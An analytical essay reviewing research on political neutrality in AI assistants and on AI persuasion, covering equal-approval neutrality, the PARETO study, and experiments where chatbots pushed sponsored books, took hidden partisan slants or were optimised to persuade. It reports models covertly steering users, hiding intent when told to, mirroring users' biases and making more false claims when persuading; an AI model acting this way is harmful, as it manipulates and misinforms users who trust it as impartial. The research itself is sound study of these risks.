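Uniform neutrality requires a system to treat all users alike and comparable subjects alike. People in liberal and conservative states should get equally useful replies about where to register to vote, and questions about Donald Trump and Barack Obama should get replies of similar warmth. The system can't personalise its answers, since it has to ignore what it knows about the user. Its answers can also all be slanted in the same way, because consistency doesn't guarantee that any single answer is balanced.

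Under reflective neutrality, the system mirrors each user's bias, much as a therapist repeats a patient's thought back without judging it. The comparison is rather strained, because people don't see a therapist for information on subjects like tax policy. Users of such a system get what they want, but may hear less from the other side. Models already do this, though nobody calls it neutrality. *Artificial intelligence acts as an ‘ideological chameleon’ and may deepen political polarization* (La Banca, 2026) reports that Brazilian researchers tested 21 models and found that all of them shifted towards the user's bias.

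The last approximation is neutrality through diversity, in which many slanted systems compete and users consult several or choose among them. Buyl and colleagues favour diversity, and would rather have regulators prevent monopolies than enforce neutrality. De Bie compares this to a free press. But users would need to know how each system leans, which developers seldom disclose, and they might choose one whose slant matches their own views. Fisher and colleagues add that most current models lean liberal, so the market isn't yet diverse enough.

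Fisher and colleagues rate all eight approximations on utility, safety, clarity, fairness and user agency, and none does well on all five. They rate only refusal, avoidance and uniform neutrality as safe, and only these three as restricting users' agency. A developer who follows this scheme therefore has to choose between protecting users from slanted material and letting them see it. The list also supports the worry about baselines, because it includes both uniform and reflective neutrality, and a system that moves towards one moves away from the other. The eight therefore can't all approximate the same thing.

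The researchers also tested four older models to see which approximations of neutrality they used. GPT-4o presented several views on 99.3% of political opinion questions. DeepSeek's R1 took a side without saying so on about 21% of them, and Llama 3.3 did so on about 8%. On questions about universal human rights, the researchers thought a model should simply answer, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several views 68.8% of the time and avoided the question 16.7% of the time. Whether Claude was being neutral or evasive depends on whether one thinks those rights are open to debate. GPT-4o classified the answers, including its own, and agreed with human checkers only 75% of the time, so small differences mean little.

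### Maximum equal approval

In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025), Jonathan Stray of the University of California, Berkeley, proposes letting the people who disagree judge whether an AI is neutral. Stray rejects two simpler definitions.

One definition of neutrality is that the AI has no effect on what people believe. A developer could try to build this by measuring users' voting intentions before and after each conversation and training the model to keep the change at zero. But if a user was about to learn something that gave them good reason to change their vote, the model could meet its target only by hiding the information, arguing against it or lying. Researchers have met the same problem in robotics, where a robot penalised for any change to its surroundings may start preventing changes that people make.

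Under the other definition, a neutral AI makes only true statements. Stray objects that it is easy to mislead people with true statements, for instance by choosing unrepresentative examples or leaving out an important fact. Even very biased news outlets rarely need to lie outright. A system meant to present only the facts still needs a way to decide which facts matter, and people's politics affect what they think matters.

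Stray's alternative borrows from Wikipedia's neutrality policy, under which the main parties to a dispute should all be able to agree that an article presents their views fairly, even if they disagree with each other. Stray turns this into the equal-approval standard, which he calls maximum equal approval. Both sides must approve of an answer at the same rate, and that rate must be as high as possible. Approving of an answer means agreeing that it fairly includes one's own perspective, even if it isn't the answer one wanted.

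Suppose there are three possible answers to a question about rent control (the figures are invented).

| Answer | Approval from supporters | Approval from opponents | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
| B | 80% | 50% | 65% | 30 points |
| C | 40% | 40% | 40% | 0 points |

The rule picks A. B has the highest average, but it achieves this by pleasing supporters and displeasing opponents. C is as equal between the two sides as A, but both sides like it less.

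Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, state the rule formally. They first discard any answer that another answer beats with one side without doing worse with the other. The answers that remain form the Pareto frontier. In the example, A eliminates C, while A and B both stay because each does better with one of the sides. If s₁ and s₂ are the two sides' approval of an answer y, and P is the frontier, the rule chooses

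y\* = arg min |s₁(y) − s₂(y)|, for y in P

which means the answer on the frontier with the smallest gap. If an answer D had 75% and 61% approval, it would eliminate A, since both sides prefer it, and the rule would choose D despite its gap of 14 points. The rule therefore doesn't sacrifice approval from both sides just to make the figures match. It can still be costly, though. With 90% and 59% approval, D would lose to A, because one side's extra 30 points wouldn't make up for the other side's single lost point.

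Measuring neutrality by equal approval means accepting that neutrality depends on the judge and using judges from both sides. It also rests on a value judgment, that people who disagree deserve equal respect. Stray acknowledges this and thinks that AI systems neither can nor should be value-free.

### Testing equal approval on 7,434 people

Stray and colleagues tested the idea in a large study and released the data under the name PARETO. They chose 20 US policy disputes that turn mainly on values, such as abortion, gun control and the minimum wage. Each participant's answer to a standard survey question determined which side of a dispute they were on. For each dispute, they adapted ten user questions, nearly all from Reddit posts, for a total of 200 prompts. The questions ranged from strongly for a policy through neutral to strongly against it.

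Each prompt had eight answers, 1,600 in total. Five models each wrote a default answer with minimal instructions. GPT 5.4 also wrote one answer for each side and a balanced answer with a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs and reasonable disagreement. The 7,434 American participants each read four answers on different issues without knowing which model had written them. They rated every answer on seven statements, giving 208,152 ratings. The main statement was "I approve of this AI response". Strong disagreement counted as 0 and strong agreement as 1, so the scores below show average strength of approval, not percentages of people.

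| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Issues where it best met the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 3 |
| GPT 5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 3 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0 |
| Llama Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0 |
| GPT 5.4, conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0 |
| GPT 5.4, liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0 |
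| GPT 5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 12 |

The balanced answer best met the rule on 12 of the 20 issues. On average, people's approval was less than 10% lower for the balanced answer than for one that took their own side. The default answers from GPT, Llama, Gemini and Claude all pleased liberals more than conservatives, and the gap was widest for GPT.

Grok's default answers had almost no gap between liberals and conservatives, but they show why equality isn't enough. They reached the frontier on only one of the 20 issues. On each of the other 19, another answer did better with one side without doing worse with the other. Grok's overall balance also includes opposite leans that cancel out. Its answers pleased liberals more on abortion and affirmative action, and conservatives more on deportation and taxing the wealthy.

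Every issue had at least one answer that scored above 0.60 with both sides. The best answers on school vouchers and on legal protection for hate speech reached 0.70 with both, although most default answers on those issues pleased conservatives more than liberals. High scores from both sides were harder to get on abortion and healthcare. Conservatives' approval fell by 26% when they got the balanced answer on abortion instead of one on their own side. Liberals' approval fell by 14% in the same comparison on moving police funding to social services. Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to people disapproving of giving the other side any space.

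That is not quite Stray's original definition, since someone can disapprove of an answer while accepting that it represents their own view fairly. When participants judged whether an answer was fair, the average loss from balance was no more than 2%. The researchers' seven statements gave similar results overall, but for the most bitter disputes the choice of statement could affect how neutral an answer appears.

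Charged prompts significantly lowered approval, most of all for the default answers. OpenAI also found more bias when its prompts used charged language. A person who asks an angry question may therefore get a worse answer by either OpenAI's standard or the public's, and benchmarks made of carefully worded survey questions would not detect this.

Participants strongly disliked about 8% of the answers they read overall, but only 4% of the balanced ones. In explaining their ratings, they complained about one-sidedness, oversimplification and boilerplate. Some objected that an answer considered certain groups, such as women, and ignored others. Some found it dehumanising when an answer weighed costs and benefits on a moral question. When they disliked a balanced answer, they were more likely to call it unclear or say it presented a second side that didn't exist. One participant wrote of school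 vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin". Another wrote that Gemini's default answer on the minimum wage made them think of the issue in a way they hadn't before. Under the definition of neutrality that Stray rejects, that effect would count as a failure.

The study supports the claim that opposing sides can approve of the same answer, but it doesn't establish how high equal approval can go. It compared only eight answers to each prompt. About 19 people read each answer, so the study's averages across issues are far more reliable than its results for any single answer. Participants judged replies to questions other people had asked. The balanced answers had a fixed, short format that the default answers lacked, which may explain part of their success.

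### Truth, sides and false balance

The most obvious objection is that people can approve of answers that are false. Stray and colleagues reply that most political controversies involve values, and that even disputes about facts are often disputes about which sources to trust. They also expect the rule to favour accuracy, because if an answer misleads readers in favour of one side, the other side will object and the answer's approval will fall. A similarly partisan process has worked in crowdsourced fact-checking, where political opponents have a motive to find each other's errors.

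This reply is plausible when one side benefits from an error and the other can detect it, but it fails when both sides share the mistake. If supporters and opponents of a voucher scheme all believe it costs twice what it does, an answer with the correct figure may seem wrong to everyone, and one that repeats the mistake may win more approval from both sides. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that whether their rule encourages accuracy is an open question. Their participants rated answers but did not check them.

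Somebody also has to decide which sides count. Stray would include positions that many people hold or that affect many people, and thinks a survey could handle perhaps three to five. He admits that choosing the positions is the hardest part of his proposal, and that someone could manipulate the system by making a fringe view look popular in its training data. Stray and colleagues later suggested a mathematical method that picks a fixed number of positions to represent a population. With four positions and 1,000 people, any sufficiently like-minded group of at least 250 would be guaranteed a place. The method includes positions because people hold them, whether or not they are plausible.

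But someone still has to choose the number of positions and the population to survey. Stray mentions research in which models gave different answers about which country Nagorno-Karabakh belongs to, depending on whether the question was in Armenian or Azerbaijani. Equal approval offers a way to settle on one answer, but a survey of Armenians and Azerbaijanis could favour a different answer from a survey of Americans. Choosing whom to survey is a version of the baseline problem that Raz raised for states.

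A related objection is that neutrality can be unfair when one side is more powerful. In an example Raz discussed, a father stays out of a quarrel between his two children, knowing that the older and stronger one will win. Raz thought the father might be neutral and still unfair to the younger child. Critics could say the same of an assistant that gives a powerful group and a vulnerable one equal weight. Stray and colleagues reply that their rule gives small groups more influence than their numbers would, that favouring the weaker side could drive the stronger one to a different source, and that people often dispute which side is weaker. These are good reasons to make equal weight the default, but they don't show that it is always fair. Stray and colleagues accept that one side's approval may sometimes deserve more weight.

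Finally, a false balance can win approval, because many people like hearing their own view alongside its rival, whether or not the two have equal support. Stray argues that most users shouldn't have to read the case for a flat Earth, but he would have an assistant include the best arguments for it when the user is a flat-earther, in the hope that the arguments for a round Earth will prove more convincing. He and his colleagues add that leaving out a dangerous idea won't contain it once it has many followers, and that a group shut out of democratic debate may turn against democracy. They make an exception for cases such as incitement to imminent violence.

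These replies work better for disputes about values than for disputes about facts, which the study deliberately left out. An answer that gave one paragraph to the claim that the climate is changing and another to the claim that it isn't might win similar approval from both sides, but it would break OpenAI's rule against false neutrality and leave readers who trusted it worse informed.

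## The case that configured goals drive influence

Some researchers worry more about a campaign that configures an AI system to win votes, or a shop that configures one to increase sales, than about a developer that gives a weak claim too much space, possibly in an attempt to be fair. They see configured goals as the main danger, so they think controlling the goals people give to AI systems matters more than requiring every answer to be neutral.

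A goal can slant an answer without making any sentence in it false, as in the campaign group's invented reply on the minimum wage. The goal may do this by changing which facts the model selects, how many it gives and how it words them. Researchers can test this by changing only the instruction and measuring what users then think or do.

### A bookshop with sponsored titles

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) came close to changing only the goal. They asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles, and told them they would receive it. Some readers used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers randomly labelled a fifth of the books as sponsored, so on average these books suited readers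 no better than the others.

Two versions of the chatbot looked identical and showed the sponsored book first. In one, the model described every book neutrally, and 26.8% of readers chose a sponsored title. In the other, the model had instructions to nudge readers towards sponsored titles, and 61.2% chose one. Readers choosing at random would have picked a sponsored title about 20% of the time. On the search page, which also put sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of readers chose one. Adding the goal therefore had a large effect, far greater than that of moving from a search page to a chat. Results did not differ significantly among the five models.

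The models seldom fabricated anything, and fabrications were only 3 percentage points more common in descriptions of sponsored books than in descriptions of the others. But the descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average, and the models often attached warnings to the competing books or described them flatly. Readers were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the model had undersold the alternatives in these ways. This is only a correlation, because the models chose their own tactics.

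Only 22.3% of people who talked to the persuasive chatbot reported any bias. When the researchers told the model to hide its intent, 14.6% reported bias and 40.7% still chose a sponsored book. With a warning and "Sponsored" labels, 55.5% chose a sponsored book, which was not significantly below the 61.2% who did so without them.

Afterwards, readers could swap their book for one dollar. Those who had used a persuasive chatbot were no more likely to swap than the others, which Salvi and colleagues take as a sign of genuine conviction. But more than 60% of readers in every group took the dollar, although the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40. Most of them evidently cared little which book they had picked, and people are probably easier to steer when they care little. The experiment covered one cheap product and one session, so it can't show how well the same instruction would work for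 selling a mortgage. A real advertiser, though, would match products to buyers, which might work better than promoting books at random.

### Partisan chatbots

Political opinions should be harder to change, because people already have political loyalties. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats each talk to one of three versions of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. Hidden instructions made one version liberal and another conservative, and the third was a neutral control. The participants didn't know that the versions differed.

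In the first task, participants gave their opinions on obscure topics before and after discussing them with the chatbot. Conservatives usually support two of the topics, including covenant marriage, which is harder to end than ordinary marriage. Liberals usually support the other two, including the Lacey Act of 1900, a wildlife law. On the liberal topics, the conservative chatbot's effect, measured as the natural logarithm of an odds ratio, was 1.44 for Democrats and 1.42 for Republicans. Since e^1.44 is about 4.2, the odds of a larger shift to the right were roughly four times as high for Democrats who used the conservative chatbot as for Democrats who used the control.

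On the conservative topics, Democrats moved towards whichever side their chatbot took, and Republicans moved left with the liberal chatbot. Republicans did not move further right with the conservative one, probably because they already agreed with it. On the liberal topics, the liberal chatbot had no more effect than the control, because the control also moved both parties to the left. This is an early hint that a system can influence people without a goal.

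In the second task, participants acted as a mayor and divided a budget among public safety, education, veterans and welfare. They discussed their plan with the chatbot and then revised it. Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot moved 5.7% of the budget out of education and put 5.5% more into veterans' services. Republicans who talked to the liberal chatbot took 6.6% out of public safety and put 5.0% more into education. All four changes differed significantly from those in the control group.

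Fisher and colleagues also found that the three versions of the chatbot used much the same persuasion techniques, such as repetition and appeals to authority, when arguing about the budget, but raised different considerations. The conservative version talked about citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, and the liberal one about equity and vulnerable residents. This fits the proposed mechanism, in which a goal works mainly by changing which considerations the chatbot raises.

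Recognising a chatbot's bias did not seem to protect people from its influence. About 54% of the people who used a partisan chatbot recognised its bias, and they shifted about as much as those who didn't. The groups were small, though, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Knowledge of AI gave slightly more protection. Democrats who said they knew more about AI than most people were less affected on the conservative topics, and there were weaker signs of the same pattern in two parts of the budget task. Fisher and colleagues suggest educating users, but this evidence is too weak to rely on. People rated their own knowledge, and those who rate it highly may differ from others in many ways.

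The partisan chatbots took fairly obvious sides. Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, tested a subtler slant in conversations about US defence spending. They recruited 514 people, of whom 336 finished. Participants rated their preferred level of spending from 1 (substantially lower) to 8 (substantially higher), exchanged at least six messages with one of three chatbots, and rated it again. Two chatbots had instructions to "persuasively convince" the user, one to increase the budget and one to decrease it, by appealing to fiscal conservatism without naming it. The third was told to stay balanced.

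Preferred spending rose by an average of 0.18 points with the Increase chatbot, and fell by 0.25 with the neutral chatbot and 0.44 with the Decrease chatbot. The 0.43-point gap between Increase and neutral is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.009). The 0.19-point gap between Decrease and neutral could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41), although the paper's abstract claims an effect for the value-framed chatbots in general. People who talked to the Decrease chatbot did lower their ratings significantly, but ratings fell more than half as much with the neutral chatbot, so the Decrease goal may have added nothing.

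Wise and colleagues tested the effect of giving chatbots a persuasive goal and found a modest effect in one direction. They instructed two chatbots to persuade and a neutral one not to, and none of their published prompts specifies which facts to mention. The prompts therefore don't support their description of the experiment as a test of whether framing alone can influence people when the facts are held constant.

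Wise and colleagues also report a backfire effect, in which people whose values clash with the chatbot's message move the other way. This would limit the danger of partisan systems if it were common. But 12 of 35 conservatives wanted more spending after talking to the Decrease chatbot, compared with 9 of 35 after talking to the neutral one. The researchers count 32 of the 62 liberals who talked to the Increase chatbot as backfiring, but those 32 left their ratings unchanged. Another 23 raised theirs, in line with the chatbot's message.

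### What makes a persuasive system more persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) worked on a much larger scale in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, running three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. They instructed the models to argue for a particular position, and participants rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Because the researchers varied the models, their training and their prompts, they could estimate how much each contributed to persuasion.

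Model size affected users' opinions less than many people had feared. When the researchers gave open models of different sizes the same conversational training, using ten times as much computing power to build a model added about 1.8 points to its effect on opinion. Among models that companies had trained in their own ways, size made no reliable difference.

Post-training could matter more than computing power. Two versions of GPT-4o, which the researchers believe were the same size, differed by 3.5 points, more than the 3.2 points they would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

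Hackenburg and colleagues also tried training models to be more persuasive. Training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most successful conversations had no significant effect. A second method used a separate model, trained on 56,283 conversations, to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points for open models and 0.6 for the companies' models. It also raised a small Llama model from about 6 points to 9, level with a much larger GPT-4o. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025), which marked the paper's publication in *Science*, gives the gain from persuasion training as up to 51%, but the usual gain for a company's model was far smaller.

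Prompting took the fewest resources of the methods. A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points. It moved opinion by 10.6 points, or 27% more, when told to concentrate on facts and evidence. Some techniques from psychology did worse than the basic instruction to persuade, including moral reframing, which ties a policy to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader first draws out the listener's views.

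Personalisation added only 0.4 points on average, and no method added more than one point. The researchers gave the models people's initial opinions and reasons, and in some versions also details such as age, education and party. This small effect is surprising because many warnings about AI persuasion concern messages tailored to each voter. It also suggests that banning the use of personal data would leave most of the persuasive effect in place.

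### Why more information meant less accuracy

The fact-heavy prompt seems to have worked best because it made models produce more claims. Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable claims in each conversation and found that each additional claim was associated with 0.3 more points of opinion change. Differences in the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between versions, and 75% among the companies' models. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation with the fact-heavy prompt and fewer than 10 with other prompts.

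Making more claims could be more persuasive for several reasons. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include an argument that a particular person finds convincing. People may also take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. The experiments don't show which of these explanations is right.

Accuracy usually fell as the number of claims rose. A model with web search rated 81% of the claims across all conversations as accurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. The newer GPT-4o's accuracy was 78% with other prompts but 62% with the fact-heavy prompt. In the second experiment, GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56%. Selecting replies for persuasiveness also lowered the open models' accuracy by about 2 percentage points.

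The evidence suggests that the false claims were not what persuaded people. When the researchers told a large Llama model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Among versions that made the same total number of claims, those with more false ones were also no more persuasive. The errors seem to be a by-product of making many claims, plausibly because a model runs out of well-established facts for its side and keeps making claims.

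Persuasion can bring many inaccurate claims as a by-product. In the most persuasive conversations, the models made 22.1 claims on average, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, or six to seven claims. An average conversation had 5.6 claims, of which 16% were inaccurate, or about one. The most persuasive conversations moved opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who were initially opposed.

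### AI against expert persuaders

If persuasion depends on supplying many claims quickly, AI systems should be more persuasive than even skilled people. An overlapping team, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, using 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who weren't told whether their partner was human. The AI systems, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had instructions to persuade with information. The control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

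The human persuaders included members of the public, 19 professional canvassers, 56 elite debaters (four of them world champions) and the winners of an online persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them came back for eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place.

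| Human persuader | Opinion change compared with control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited some of the AI systems to the debaters' length and speed, the number of claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The AI had led because it made more arguments than the champion debaters, not because it made better ones in the same number of words.

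This result complicates the case for controlling goals. The slower AI had the same goal as the faster one and moved people 4.2 points less. Reply length is usually a default setting, so a deployer could weaken a persuasive system considerably without changing its goal.

In the last experiment, canvassers and Claude Opus 4.6 each tried to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. Claude increased the average donation by 21.3p compared with the control, while the canvassers increased it by 6.6p. The canvassers had to type everything and couldn't paste in prepared text, which put them at a disadvantage. Fundraisers who meet donors in person, or who already know them, might do better.

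### Paid participants, obscure issues and fading effects

All of these researchers paid people to take part, and paid participants may sit through arguments that others would ignore. In the UK experiments of 2025, people could leave after two exchanges without losing money and stayed for seven on average, but they had already signed up for a study. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that long, fact-heavy conversations may be hard to achieve elsewhere. The objection is fairly strong against claims about political campaigns, which have to win people's attention first, but weaker for shopping assistants and chatbots, whose users start the conversation.

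The worry about unfamiliar issues applies mainly to the opinion task, which used covenant marriage and the Lacey Act. People know more about defence spending, and the UK experiments covered healthcare, immigration and taxation. In the comparison with experts, 48% of people who began by opposing a position supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24–34% across the groups of human persuaders. Evidently, people could still be persuaded when they knew the issue or initially disagreed. But voting for a candidate is a bigger step than agreeing with a policy, and none of these experiments measured voting.

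Durability is a more serious problem. The studies of partisan chatbots, defence spending and books measured only immediate effects. In the 2025 UK experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the expert comparison, participants were contacted again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither group still had a detectable effect on donations.

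The remaining effect is small, at 1.9 points on a 100-point scale of agreement, and it doesn't mean that 1.9% of people would vote differently. But it is evidence against the suspicion that participants only told the researchers what they wanted to hear, since that would probably not last for months. Campaigns could also hold their conversations in the week before an election, or repeat them, though nobody has yet shown whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

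The choice of control group also affects how much influence one can attribute to the goal. In both studies led by Hackenburg, the control group had no persuasive conversation or talked about something else. A balanced discussion of the same issue might have changed some of those people's views too. The bookshop and partisan chatbot studies provide better evidence because their control groups discussed the same books and topics.

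### Is accurate persuasion objectionable?

If a system with a persuasive goal made only accurate claims, anyone who changed their mind after hearing them would have done so for reasons, which is what people usually hope for from public debate. Hackenburg and colleagues note in the 2026 paper that such systems could leave citizens better informed and help small charities compete with rich ones. They also point out that these systems should be compared with the persuasion people would otherwise meet, much of which is already selective or misleading. An accurate chatbot with a persuasive goal might be an improvement on a typical campaign leaflet.

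Still, as Stray pointed out, true statements can mislead by what they leave out. If a council were voting on a bypass, there might be ten true facts in favour of the road and ten against it. A chatbot with the goal of winning support could present only the facts in favour, and one with the opposite goal could present only those against. Both chatbots' users would hear only true statements, but they would reach opposite conclusions because of who had deployed the chatbot. A user learns little about the road's merits from ten facts in its favour if the system would have found ten facts for whichever side it was configured to support.

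Courts let lawyers select facts that favor their side because everyone knows whom a lawyer represents and the other side gets to reply. A user who takes an assistant for an impartial adviser has neither protection. They will reasonably assume that it has mentioned the most important facts, and give those facts more weight than if a lobbyist had presented them. Wise and colleagues add that people may come to regard the system's arguments as their own views, clarified. The objection is therefore to one-sidedness that the user didn't ask for and doesn't know about.

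The evidence also gives little reason to expect persuasive AI systems to be accurate. In the comparison with experts, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People who heard a larger share of false claims were barely more likely to think their partner had made things up (correlation of 0.05). They felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. Users can't be relied on to filter out errors, so accuracy depends largely on the people who train and instruct the system.

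Those people also choose the goal, which is the best argument for regulating it. In the bookshop, the sponsored titles were chosen at random, so nothing about a reader's needs justified pushing one book over another. Salvi and colleagues propose keeping recommendations separate from commercial aims and having independent auditors inspect system prompts. An auditor could easily find an instruction to favour sponsored books, but it would be harder to find a goal that a developer had added through post-training.

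Some deployers would also escape such controls. Anybody can download and modify the small Llama model that caught up with GPT-4o, so a group that wanted a persuasive chatbot wouldn't need a large developer's permission. Rules on goals would work best for companies that regulators can inspect, such as large shops and the developers.

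## The case that defaults influence users without any goal

Rules about which goals an AI system can be given would not cover influence that nobody configured. In the experiments on partisan chatbots and on defence spending, people's opinions also changed after they talked to the neutral chatbots.

On this view, removing persuasive goals would reduce an AI system's influence but wouldn't end it. A system with no goal still has defaults for what it mentions first, which words it uses, how much it writes, and whether it agrees with the user. Any of these defaults could affect what the user thinks.

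### The cafeteria argument

The argument comes from research on choice architecture, the design of the settings in which people choose. Sunstein and Thaler (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, imagine a cafeteria director who notices that customers take more of whatever comes early in the line. She could put first the food she thinks is best for them, arrange the food at random, try to make everyone as obese as possible, or give customers what they would have chosen anyway. Often she can't carry out the last option, though it sounds neutral, because if the order affects what people choose, many of them have no settled preference for her to follow. She still has to put some food first, and customers will take more of it.

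Sunstein and Thaler collected evidence of three kinds of influence. The first is the default rule. When one company enrolled new employees in a retirement plan unless they opted out, initial enrolment rose from 49% to 86%. The second is framing. Patients are far more likely to agree to a procedure if they hear that 90% of people are alive five years later than if they hear that 10% are dead. The third is anchoring, the influence of the first number people see. In a study of road safety, researchers first showed some people £25 and others £75, then worked out the least and the most each would pay to reduce a risk. The £75 group's minimum was higher than the £25 group's maximum.

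An assistant makes similar choices whenever it puts one recommendation first, describes a risk or mentions a figure. For example, it could say that nine in ten jobs would survive a new minimum wage or that one in ten would be lost (invented figures), and both would be equally true.

Asking users questions probably leaves them more room to reason, but somebody or something still has to choose the questions, and that choice affects what users consider. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) proposes systems that ask questions to help users think instead of nudging them towards a particular conclusion. Yet an assistant that asks "What about small firms?" directs attention away from low earners. Sunstein and Thaler made a similar point about employers who require every employee to choose whether to join the retirement plan. They argued that forcing a choice is another arrangement with effects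 of its own, since it produced more enrolments than leaving people out by default and fewer than enrolling them automatically.

### Where a conversation differs from a cafeteria

The analogy works best for subjects on which people have no firm opinion. Sunstein and Thaler limit their own claim, noting that no default would persuade most workers to save 99% of their income. Similarly, someone with strong views on abortion is unlikely to abandon them because of the order of two paragraphs.

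The cafeteria analogy works less well for omissions. Sunstein and Thaler's defence of defaults depends on people being free to choose something else, and a cafeteria customer can see the cakes behind the fruit. An assistant's user can't consider an argument the assistant left out unless they already know enough to ask for it, so in this respect a default in a conversation restricts people more than one in a cafeteria.

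A conversation also changes as it happens. *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024) contrasts chatbots with the "frequently bought together" boxes on shopping sites, which are usually static. Its example is a chatbot that talks someone out of a nearby trip by mentioning the unpredictable weather, then sends them to an affiliated travel agent. That chatbot has a goal, but chatbots without one also adapt, sometimes to the user's politics. Their influence may therefore differ between users, while a cafeteria's layout is the same for everyone. Users also have an advantage with a chatbot, because they can ask it what the other side would say.

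The most important difference is that an assistant influences people mostly by telling them things, which can give them good reasons to change their minds. Automatic enrolment works largely through inertia, and employees needn't learn anything about pensions for it to succeed. The cafeteria argument is therefore strong evidence that an assistant can't avoid influencing people, but it is little help in deciding which influence is objectionable.

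### A default summary and a slanted one

Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) tested a default and two instructed slants in one experiment, published as *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* in *PNAS Nexus*. They had 1,912 Americans read short summaries of the Seattle General Strike of 1919, in which 65,000 workers stopped work for several days, and of a 1968 student campaign for university courses on the histories and cultures of students of colour.

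Some participants read summaries taken from Wikipedia, and the rest read summaries by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers instructed the model to write the default version as a historian and teacher, and gave it political opinions from survey data for the liberal and conservative versions. All the AI summaries were factually accurate but differed in framing. Participants then gave their views on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate and whether school curricula should advance social justice. The researchers scored these views from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

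| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | Effect size (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.10 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | +0.21 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 |

All three effects are small by Cohen's d, which compares a difference with the usual spread of people's answers. Nobody had asked the default version to persuade anyone, but relative to Wikipedia it had half the effect of the liberal instruction. Its effect was about as large as that of the conservative instruction, but in the opposite direction.

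This comparison uses Wikipedia as the baseline, which makes the conservative instruction look half as strong as the liberal one. Measured from GPT-4o's own default, it looks twice as strong, because the liberal instruction added 0.10 points and the conservative one subtracted 0.21. Raz's problem of baselines applies here too. The experiment shows that GPT-4o and Wikipedia left readers with slightly different opinions, but it can't show by itself which of the two was slanted. Separately, Shu and colleagues found that GPT-4o tended to give a liberal framing to a wide range of similar events, including anti-union protests and anti-Black race riots, even without the instruction to write as a historian.

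A bigger weakness is that the default summaries had no significant effect on liberals, moderates or conservatives when each group was analyzed separately. The liberal summaries moved all three groups by similar amounts, between 0.18 and 0.21 points. Smaller groups make small effects harder to detect, but the researchers' further analysis found moderate support for no effect in each group. The effect of the default is therefore much less certain than the effect of the liberal instruction.

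The choice of events probably contributed to the effect as well. The researchers picked events that few people know about. Daniel Karell, the senior researcher, says in Dolan's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (2026) that summaries of the September 11 attacks would probably have had no effect. This fits Sunstein and Thaler's view that arrangements matter most where people have no settled preferences. In Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026), Karell calls the effects modest but says they could compound for people who often ask chatbots for facts. The team did not test this.

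GPT-4o dates from 2024, and developers have since tried to train this kind of slant out of their models. OpenAI's own test found less bias in its GPT-5 models, though it used political questions rather than requests for history. The GPT-4o experiment is good evidence that an accurate answer can influence people without a persuasive goal, but poor evidence of how much today's assistants do so.

### Comparing chatbots with citizens' deliberation

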